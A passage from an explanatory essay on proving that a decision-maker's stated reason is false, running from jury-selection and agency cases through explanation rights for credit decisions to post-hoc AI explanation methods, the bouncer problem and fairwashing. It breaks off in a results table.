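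*Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) shows how much evidence can build up against a prosecutor. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the murder of four people in a furniture store, with the same lead prosecutor each time. Excluding the fifth trial, for which nobody had recorded the potential jurors' race, the prosecution tried to strike 41 of the 42 black potential jurors it could have struck. At the sixth trial it struck five of six. It had asked those five 145 questions, or 29 each, and had asked the 11 white people who ended up on the jury 12 questions, or about one each. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a prosecutor who questions black jurors at length may be searching for a reason to cite later, as the lying loan officer did in the applicant's file.

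The prosecution said it had struck one of the five, Carolyn Wright, partly because she knew several defence witnesses. But Winona is a small town, and the prosecution asked no follow-up questions of white potential jurors who also knew many people in the case. Thomas argued in dissent that the black jurors' closer ties to Flowers and his family explained why they were asked more questions. The majority overturned the conviction, but did not say that any one piece of evidence would have been enough. Most defendants have less evidence to point to, because few are tried six times by the same prosecutor.

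The comparison with white jurors is often the only evidence available. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), a prosecutor had struck four of five black potential jurors at a murder trial in Mississippi. He said that one had returned to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and the fourth, like the defendant, was a young, unmarried father. The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on. A jury of 11 white people and one black person sentenced Terry Pitchford to death.

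All four statements about the jurors might be true. To test whether they were the prosecutor's real reasons, the trial judge needed to know whether the prosecutor had kept white jurors in similar circumstances, as Pitchford's lawyers later claimed. The judge twice cut the lawyers off when they tried to return to the issue. The Mississippi Supreme Court held that they had given up the argument by not making it in time. In May 2026, after Pitchford had spent more than 20 years in prison, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that this holding was unreasonable.

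### An agency's reason

An employer can give its reason for the first time in court, but a US government agency generally can't. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court must judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit fully from shares they had bought while the company was being reorganised. The Commission relied on what it believed were settled court-made rules about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the refusal, and it would not uphold the decision on other grounds that the agency's lawyers offered.

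This rule prevents lawyers from inventing a better reason later, but it doesn't show that the original reason was real, because an official can comply by writing down a false reason on the day of the decision. The agency can also decide the case again. The commission reconsidered the managers' case, reached the same result with reasoning drawn from its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

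Courts normally presume that officials act in good faith, and won't question them about their thinking without a strong showing of bad faith. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is an exception. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Critics feared the question would discourage immigrant households from responding.

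But emails and other internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since he took office in 2017. His staff looked for another agency that would ask for it, and the Justice Department made its request only after Ross himself had contacted the attorney general. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the voting-rights reason, the only one Ross had given, seemed to have been "contrived". The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, and within weeks the government dropped the question.

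Roberts also found that the evidence before Ross was enough to justify including a citizenship question, but the Court struck down the decision because the stated reason was not the real one. Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere.

The Court did not say what Ross's real reason was. It did not need to, because a federal agency must give a genuine reason for its decisions and can lose once a court finds that its reason was false. The discrimination statute puts no such duty on an employer, so Hicks still had to prove that the managers had acted because of his race.

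### When the evidence runs out

Comparable cases are persuasive because they can show that the stated reason did not lead to the same result for someone else. But cases are seldom exactly alike, and an employer can usually point to a difference. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Aikens, 2026), an employee's lawyer asked the Supreme Court whether courts may dismiss a claim solely because the employee has no "nearly identical" colleague to compare herself with. Someone in a one-off job may have no similar colleague. There may be many applicants similar to the woman who was refused a loan, but the bank holds their files.

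Records made at the time of a decision can contradict what the decision-maker says later. In 1987, an all-white jury in Georgia sentenced Timothy Foster, a black man, to death. Nearly 20 years later, his lawyers used the state's open-records law to obtain the prosecution's notes. Someone had highlighted the black potential jurors' names in green, and five of the six people on a list headed "definite NO's" were black. The prosecutor had told the trial judge that striking one of the people on that list was a last-minute decision. The Supreme Court ruled for Foster in 2016.

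A careful person leaves no such notes, and anyone can record a false reason in the file at the time of the decision as easily as a true one. In the loan example, the lying officer's file would show a short credit history and not mention age. The officer who misremembers would have the same file, which misled her when she read it. A judge who treats the file as independent support for her testimony would in effect count the same evidence twice.

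A decision-maker who keeps changing the reason may be making it up. Ross first said he had acted on the Justice Department's request, but three months later he wrote that he had been considering the question before the request and had asked whether the department would make it. Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*, a note from a law firm that represents employers, describes a federal appeals court decision about an Iraqi-born plaintiff who said his employer had retaliated against him for complaining of discrimination. The court criticised the trial judge for focusing too narrowly on whether the employer's explanation was false and not also considering its inconsistency, its timing, departures from normal procedure and the treatment of comparable employees. But a changing story is weak evidence by itself, because even honest people's memories shift and a well-prepared liar can repeat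 the same reason for years.

Statistics can reveal bias that no single case would show, as they did for the prosecutor in *Flowers*. They are less useful when many people made the decisions. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia. After allowing for 39 other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was black. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but upheld the sentence 5–4, because the study did not show that anyone in McCleskey's case had acted out of racial bias.

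Discrimination law sometimes avoids the question of motive. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a group, whatever the reason for it. The Trump administration is trying to eliminate this doctrine. The Supreme Court is due to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a dispute about school admissions, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

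Mixed motives make all these kinds of evidence less useful. Suppose a bank refuses someone partly because of her age and partly because of her short credit history. If the bank's letter gives only her credit history as the reason, she can't show that the stated reason is false. Under Title VII, the main federal statute on workplace discrimination, an employer breaks the law if race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part. As Thomas argued in *Ames*, an employee can therefore have a good claim and still fail a test that requires her to prove that the employer's reason was a pretext.

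Even then, an employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway need not pay damages or give the employee the job. An employee who claims age discrimination or retaliation faces a stricter test and must show that the decision would have been different without the unlawful motive. In *Flowers*, the Supreme Court asked whether race was a substantial part of the prosecutor's motive. Roberts wrote in the census case that courts can't reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. Mixed motives that are unlawful for a prosecutor may therefore be permissible for an agency official.

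A decision-maker who acts alone, decides only once and writes nothing down leaves a court with little more than their testimony. Questioning may expose a lie but is less likely to expose a sincere mistake. The employee or applicant has the burden of proof, so she will usually lose without other evidence.

### The right to a reason from a machine

Automated decisions are easier to retrace than human ones, because a lender that keeps its model and the applicant's data can run the application again. Some laws require an explanation even if the applicant doesn't sue. These laws differ in what the explanation must contain and who can check it.

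US lenders must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the decision or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary adds that a lender using a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a main reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

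The commentary also describes how to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and give as reasons the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she received 10 points for credit history when those applicants averaged 25, and 20 points for income when they averaged 24. Credit history would come first, with a shortfall of 15 points against 4 for income. The lender may instead use the average for all applicants, which can produce a different order, so even a simple scorecard does not always have a single correct list of reasons.

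This method suits a scorecard that adds up separate points. A complex model may not give separate points for each factor, so lenders use post-hoc explanation tools. Some critics argue that these tools can't meet the legal standard. In 2022 the CFPB said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons.

The duty also depends on lenders being honest, especially when they have the most to lose by it. Regulation B forbids scoring systems from counting age against anyone aged 62 or over, so the bank that refused the 67-year-old would have to admit in its letter that it had broken the law.

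A major revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026 but left the duty to give reasons in place. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) sets out the changes, which include the removal of liability for disparate impact. Under the regulation, an applicant can therefore no longer rely on a lending policy's effects alone and has more need to know the real reason. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, argues that the new rule also severely weakens the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending.

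The applicant cannot verify the letter herself. Lenders must keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months, and a regulator or a court can demand them, but someone has to suspect a problem first. A 2023 rule would have given researchers and journalists more to work with by making lenders report their reasons for refusing small businesses, but the CFPB has since dropped that requirement, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026).

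Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person subject to certain automated decisions has the right to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency resisted giving her further details of how it had reached that rating, citing trade secrets.

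The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that the agency might tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the comparison that the loan applicant needs.

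However, the bank might vary her income or credit history and never mention age. The woman in the Austrian case could not rerun the calculation either. But the court ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official with technical help could therefore compare the explanation with the system, at least in a disputed case.

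The right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the same court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision may still fall outside the rule. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that they are still under negotiation.

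Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask an organisation for a clear explanation of a decision it made by relying on a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right can apply even when a human helped make the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

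It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide written before the law changed, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force a few days earlier. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) report.

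Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, while the main requirements for high-risk systems are in Chapter III. If the postponement covers only the Chapter III rules, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the article that defines high-risk systems is also in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until then, an applicant who needs an explanation would be safer relying on the GDPR.

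Even when Article 86 clearly applies, the organisation that must give the explanation may not be able to check it. A bank that bought its scoring model may see only the score and whatever explanation the supplier provides. The authorities that enforce the Act can demand technical documentation and, under certain conditions, the source code. Article 86 gives the applicant no such power, and it does not require the bank to prove to her that its explanation matches what the model did.

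## How do explanation methods for AI work, and what do they leave out?

Global surrogates, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are four well-known kinds of post-hoc explanation tool. With each, a developer runs a black-box model on chosen inputs and studies the outputs, so she doesn't have to follow the model's inner workings. But she can apply any of them correctly and still not learn why the model refused someone a loan.

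### Copying the model

A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box across all kinds of cases. To build one, a developer runs the black box on past loan applications and fits a short decision tree, or another readable model, to its outputs. The tree predicts what the black box will decide, not whether the applicant would repay. The developer then measures the tree's fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box.

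A surrogate can summarise on one page what a black box tends to do. But the developer fits it only to the black box's outputs, and different reasons can produce the same outputs. Suppose a black box refuses everyone over 65, accepts everyone else, and does not use employment status. Of 1,000 past applicants, 100 are over 65, and 95 of those are retired. Another 15 retired applicants are 65 or younger. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse anyone who is retired" would match the black box in 980 cases, a fidelity of 98%, but give the wrong reason for every refusal.

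High fidelity therefore doesn't establish faithfulness. The developer calculates fidelity from unaltered applications, in which age and retirement nearly always go together. To separate their effects, she would have to change only an applicant's employment status in the input and check whether the black box's decision changes.

The average also hides which people the surrogate gets wrong. In this example, it is wrong about all five people over 65 who still work. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found differences in fidelity by race and gender. It adds that explanation models tend to be less accurate near the line between acceptance and refusal, where people most need an explanation. When race and age are correlated, an explanation may also make a model look worse than it is by suggesting that the model depends on race when it depends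 on age.

A developer who can't copy the whole model well may still be able to copy its behavior near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method for this called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The straight line that Babic and Cohen's law school drew near one student's scores is the same kind of explanation.

Suppose a developer wants to know why a program classified an email as spam. LIME makes thousands of copies of the email, each with some words deleted at random, and runs the program on every copy. It then fits a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

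$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output for an altered copy $z$, and $g(z)$ is the linear model's estimate of that output. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original email $x$, so the linear model has to be most accurate near that email. The developer also limits the number of words the linear model uses, perhaps to ten, so that people can read the result.

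Like the law school's line, the result may be badly wrong about other cases. It also depends on what the developer chose to vary. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches of them, and no list of patches can convey that the colour of the whole picture mattered. They also warn that if the black box's output changes in a complicated way even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A developer can at least measure how well the line fits and report that with the explanation.

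"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested it on models simple enough that the researchers could see which words each model used, at most ten for any one text. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that the explanations were faithful to those models, but people mostly want explanations for models too complex to test this way.

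### Sharing out the score

SHAP is based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's method, from game theory, for dividing a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed in different ways. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's features as the players. The amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one applicant and a reference output, such as the average for all applicants.

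A feature's share depends on how much the output changes when that feature becomes known. Since this can depend on which other features are already known, SHAP adds the features in every possible order and averages the changes. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a group of features that doesn't include $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket contains the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

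Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this one meets three conditions. The shares and the reference output must sum to the model's actual output. A missing feature must get a share of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its share must not fall. LIME's usual settings can break the first condition, the third, or both. But the proof doesn't show that an explanation meeting these conditions answers an applicant's question.

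When a scorecard just adds up points and its features are independent of each other, SHAP gives each feature a share equal to the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points. The commentary on Regulation B suggests the same comparison to lenders, and with both methods the answer depends on whose average the lender uses.

Real features are rarely independent, and most models can't run with a feature missing. The developer has to fill the gap with values from other applicants, and her choice of applicants can change the explanation. In the earlier example, the black box refused 10% of all applicants, so for a retired applicant over 65, SHAP divides 0.9 between age and retirement. If the developer fills each gap with values from all applicants, age gets 0.9 and retirement gets nothing. If she uses only applicants who match this one on the known feature, age gets about 0.52 and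 retirement about 0.38, because most retired applicants were refused.

The first approach correctly gives no credit to a feature the model never used. But it can involve running the model on impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years of credit history, and the model may behave oddly on them. The second approach keeps the combinations realistic but gives credit to retirement, which had no effect. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way and offer the first as a simplifying approximation, so a bank's letter based on "SHAP values" could be using either.

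SHAP also takes a lot of computing. With 20 features there are more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the shares from a random sample of them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) notes that two runs on the same model and the same applicant could therefore list different features as important.

### The smallest change

An applicant who is refused a loan may care less about how much each feature counted than about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation directly identifies such a change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one on £45,000.

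To find such a statement, a program searches for the altered file $x'$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\bigl[f(x') - y'\bigr]^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first part is a penalty for missing the desired score $y'$. The second, $d(x, x')$, measures how far the altered file is from the applicant's real one. The program raises $\lambda$ until the altered file scores close enough to the target. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

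Their experiment shows how much the measure of distance matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a simple measure of distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an exam score of 20.6. When they adjusted the measure because exam scores vary over a much wider range than grades, the answer for the same student and network became a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

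For the black students in the same table, the smallest change included changing their race to white. Such a counterfactual is evidence that the model's treatment of the person depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They suggest offering people several different counterfactuals, though they think large statistical studies are probably better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

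A counterfactual also describes the model, not the applicant's life. It changes one or two inputs and holds the rest constant, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn more will also have spent less time in her current job. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system refused someone credit from why she isn't creditworthy. The model may rely on a feature that predicts repayment without causing it, and changing that feature might get her the loan without making her more able to repay it.

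### One explanation for two rules

These methods can disagree even about a model with only two features. Under rule A, a bank refuses a loan only if the applicant has both a low income and a short credit history. Under rule B, it refuses if she has either. Under either rule, the bank refuses an applicant with both and accepts a baseline applicant with neither. A refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0.

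The Shapley calculation adds the faults to the baseline applicant one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages each fault's effect. Under rule A only the second fault added causes the refusal, while under rule B only the first does. Each fault comes first in one order and second in the other, so under both rules its share is the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5.

A developer could instead start with the refused applicant and remove one fault at a time. Under rule A, removing either fault gets her the loan, so each scores 1. Under rule B, the remaining fault is still enough to refuse her, so each scores 0.

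| Calculation | Rule A (both faults needed) | Rule B (either fault is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of each fault | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of removing one fault | 1 | 0 |
| LIME weight of each fault | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Smallest change that gets the loan | Remove either fault | Remove both faults |

The LIME figures assume that a file with one fault removed counts half as much as the original, and a file with both removed counts a quarter as much. If all the files counted equally, LIME would give 0.5 under both rules, as SHAP does. The more heavily the developer discounts altered files, the closer LIME's figures come to 1 under one rule and 0 under the other.

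All the numbers in the table are correct. They differ because the methods compare the applicant with different people. The Shapley shares also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline applicant had a low income but a long credit history, credit history would get the whole share under rule A.

The applicant needs to fix only one fault under rule A but both under rule B. She can't work out which rule she faces from the Shapley shares or from a letter that only lists both faults, but she can from a complete counterfactual. Under rule A, if she learns only that a higher income would have been enough, she won't know that she could have waited for a longer credit history instead.

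Removing one fault at a time can also mislead. Under rule B, a careless reader might conclude from the two zeros that neither fault mattered. When Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a method that removed one word at a time, that method did badly on decision trees because removing a single word often had no effect. The most obvious test of the 67-year-old's loan refusal, running her application again with a different age, has the same weakness. If her age and her credit history were each enough for a refusal, changing only her age would not change the result.

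### How often do methods disagree?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always tried more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly worried when methods differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, or whether a feature had counted for or against the person. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

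The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. Two were LIME and a version of SHAP, and the other four were based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more about a model that sorted news articles by topic. When the researchers compared each method's 11 most important words, most pairs of methods put fewer than one word in ten in the same position.

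On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked the regions of an image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But two gradient methods that scored individual pixels produced unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement has the same cause as in the two-rule example. On the defendants' data, the plain gradient agreed closely with a version that averages it over slightly altered copies of the input. Two other gradient methods, which also account for the input's size or its distance from a baseline, agreed closely with each other. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. One would expect this if the first pair measures how sensitive the model is to a feature and the second measures how much the feature's current value contributed. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) also argue that we should expect LIME and SHAP to differ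 even when both are faithful, because there is no single definition of a good explanation.

This is reassuring about the methods, but less so about how people use them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, people preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer. In another third, they preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had seen such disagreements in their own work, seven had a personal rule for choosing a method, five had no clear way to decide, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

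### Pictures of the wrong thing

One way to test an explanation method is to damage the model on purpose and see whether the explanation changes. This is a better test than comparing methods, because disagreement between them can't show which one is wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network's decision.

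The first test replaced the network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing the network had learned was left. An explanation of what the network had learned should have changed completely. Some maps did change, including those from the plain gradient and GradCAM, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same throughout.

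In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so a network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, much as it had for a network trained on the correct labels. If a method produced the same map for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on real diagnoses, a doctor could learn nothing from the map about how scans relate to disease.

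Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason to call something a bird, so these maps had easily satisfied people who judged them by eye. Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, one of the methods in Krishna's study, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised much of the network, but the map no longer showed correctly which pixels counted for or against the answer.

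The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing it is not enough, because a map can change when the network changes and still misrepresent how the network reached its answer.

Recent assessments are still critical, but two prominent ones from 2026 are arguments based on earlier research, not new tests. Martens and colleagues list ways an explanation can go wrong, such as citing "employment stability" when the credit model doesn't use it. They illustrate each fault with an invented case and call for studies of how common and serious the faults are. Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that the conflict between completeness and readability, which Mattioli and colleagues also described, is an inescapable paradox for the whole project of explaining AI.

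Simplified explanations can still be useful. Even Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools have helped model builders find faults in their models.

### Finding faults in one's own model

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right about 94% of the messages kept back for testing, which would normally be a reason to trust it. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

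To check whether this was a real problem, they collected web pages about the two subjects, where the headers would be no help, and the program's accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the original messages, at 89%, but better on the web pages, at 69%. In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the program did much better on the web pages, which these people had never seen.

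In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves were standing in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change was large, but there was no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the explanations.

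In these cases the explanation gave the developers something to test, so it didn't have to be complete or even reliable. If it had been wrong, they would have lost some time and found out when they retrained the model. They also had no reason to want a misleading answer about their own program. But a developer still needs a method whose output depends on the model. Someone who used Guided Backpropagation to look for a fault in a network might see the same picture whether or not the fault was there.

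The 67-year-old loan applicant can't retrain the bank's model or test it on new data. She receives one explanation, which the bank or its supplier chose from several that may all be technically correct. The bank has an interest in choosing one that doesn't mention her age.

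## Can an outsider tell that an explanation is false?

The 67-year-old loan applicant is in much the same position as a man whom a nightclub bouncer refuses because of the colour of his skin, but who is told it was because of his white shoes. The man can see that his shoes are white, but he can't tell whether the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes. The example comes from Le Merrer and Tredan's *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020), which is about automated decisions that people receive from a company's own computers.

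Le Merrer and Tredan divide the features a company could use into those it can admit to using and those it wants to hide, perhaps because the law forbids them. They ask whether someone who sees only decisions and explanations can discover that the company used a hidden feature. They prove by a counting argument that one decision with one explanation is never enough.

Suppose a bank may consider three yes/no features: whether an applicant has a high income, whether she has a long credit history, and whether she owns her home. The answers form eight possible profiles. A rule that uses only these features must accept or refuse each profile, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The bank refuses the 67-year-old, who has a high income and her own home but a short credit history. Half of the rules, 128, refuse that profile, because each can be paired with a rule that differs only in accepting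 it. Any of the 128 could have led to her refusal without using her age.

The bank's explanation doesn't change this, since an honest bank and a lying one could send her the same letter. If the bank tells her that it refuses everyone with a short credit history, it has stated its decision for only four of the eight profiles, and 16 rules still fit.

She can learn more from other applicants. Each new profile whose outcome she learns halves the number of rules that fit, so after five profiles eight rules are left. But even if she sees one applicant with each of the eight profiles, one rule that doesn't use age will always fit them all. To show that the explanation is false, she needs two people with the same permitted features and different outcomes, because no rule based only on those features can treat them differently. Le Merrer and Tredan call these two people an incoherent pair.

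They also prove that a company using a hidden feature can't avoid creating such pairs. If all possible applicants with the same permitted features got the same result, the hidden feature would make no difference, and the company would not really be using it. Someone who could test every possible applicant would therefore find a pair. In practice there are far too many to test, and a partial search that finds no pair doesn't clear the company.

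An applicant needs less evidence if she is willing to assume that the bank's rule is sensible, meaning that a high income, a long credit history and a home never count against anyone. Only 20 of the 256 rules meet this condition, and six of those refuse the 67-year-old's profile. She would not need a perfect match, because a 40-year-old who got the loan with a low income, a short credit history and no home would be enough to show that the bank had used something else.

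If the bank had told her that it refuses everyone with a short credit history, a single successful applicant with a short history would prove it wrong. But Regulation B lets lenders just list the main factors, which is much harder to contradict than a general rule.

### Finding a matching applicant

An incoherent pair proves an explanation false only if the outsider can see every permitted feature. If the bank also considered savings, two applicants who look identical to her might have different savings. Employers make the same kind of argument in court when an employee points to a colleague they treated better. The number of features can be large. Le Merrer and Tredan cite earlier research that found up to 893 in use for placing adverts on Facebook.

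The bank's rule must also stay the same and not involve chance. A bank that updated its model on Wednesday could refuse one applicant on Tuesday and accept her double on Friday without using anyone's age. A bank that accepts a few applicants at random to see whether they repay could also treat the two differently. The method also works only for decisions with mutually exclusive outcomes, such as accept or refuse. It does not work for a website's choice of adverts, because showing a user one advert does not mean refusing to show her another.

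Even when every feature is visible, comparing two applicants can expose a bank only if it uses the forbidden feature directly. A bank that used retirement as a stand-in for age and refused all retired people would treat two retired applicants alike whatever their ages, so comparing them would not expose it. Le Merrer and Tredan leave out stand-in features to keep their analysis simple.

To estimate how common incoherent pairs might be, they used the German Credit data set, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. They treated four features as hidden: age, employment, foreign status, and a feature combining sex with marital status. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict the label. They then gave each of 50 customers the hidden features of every other customer in turn, leaving the other features unchanged.

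Swapping all four hidden features at once changed the prediction in 4.25% of cases on average. Swapping only age changed it in 1.40%, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. At these average rates, someone testing random pairs would need 107 pairs that differ in all four features, or 327 that differ only in age, for a 99% chance of finding a conflict. Le Merrer and Tredan give higher figures, 160 and 368. The rates varied widely among the 30 networks.

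A regulator who can run the model can easily do a few hundred tests, but they are impractical for the applicant, who would have to file hundreds of false applications or find hundreds of pairs of strangers who match on 20 features. A company can also limit how many requests it accepts from one person and block anyone who exceeds the limit.

These networks had not been built to discriminate, and more serious discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a bank accepts 50% of younger applicants but only 40% of older ones with the same permitted features, and would have accepted every successful older applicant if she had been younger. Then outcomes differ in one matched pair in ten, and checking 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding a conflict. The older applicants' acceptance rate is four-fifths of the younger applicants' rate, which is the borderline in a common American test for disparate impact.

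People can also pool what they know. Le Merrer and Tredan mention researchers who ran 43 Uber accounts to study how the company raised its prices at busy times. Loan applicants who did something similar would have to show each other their savings and employment records.

### Making an unfair model look fair

The bouncer's lie concerns one person. A company facing an auditor or a group of complaints may have to explain its whole model, and it might offer a surrogate. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) investigates whether a surrogate can closely imitate an unfair model and still look much fairer. It calls the use of such an explanation fairwashing, defined as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value.

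They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable result:

$$\text{unfairness} = \bigl|\,P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{favourable} \mid \text{group 2})\,\bigr|$$

If a model gives a favourable result to 30% of men and 17% of women, its unfairness is 0.13, the difference between the two rates. A model with equal rates scores 0.

One of their black boxes used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and they compared its results for men and women. The other predicted whether offenders in Florida would reoffend within two years, and they compared its results by race. Each surrogate was a short list of if-then rules. For each black box, they chose the surrogate that matched its decisions most often while being at most half as unfair.

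| Data | Decisions the surrogate matched | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

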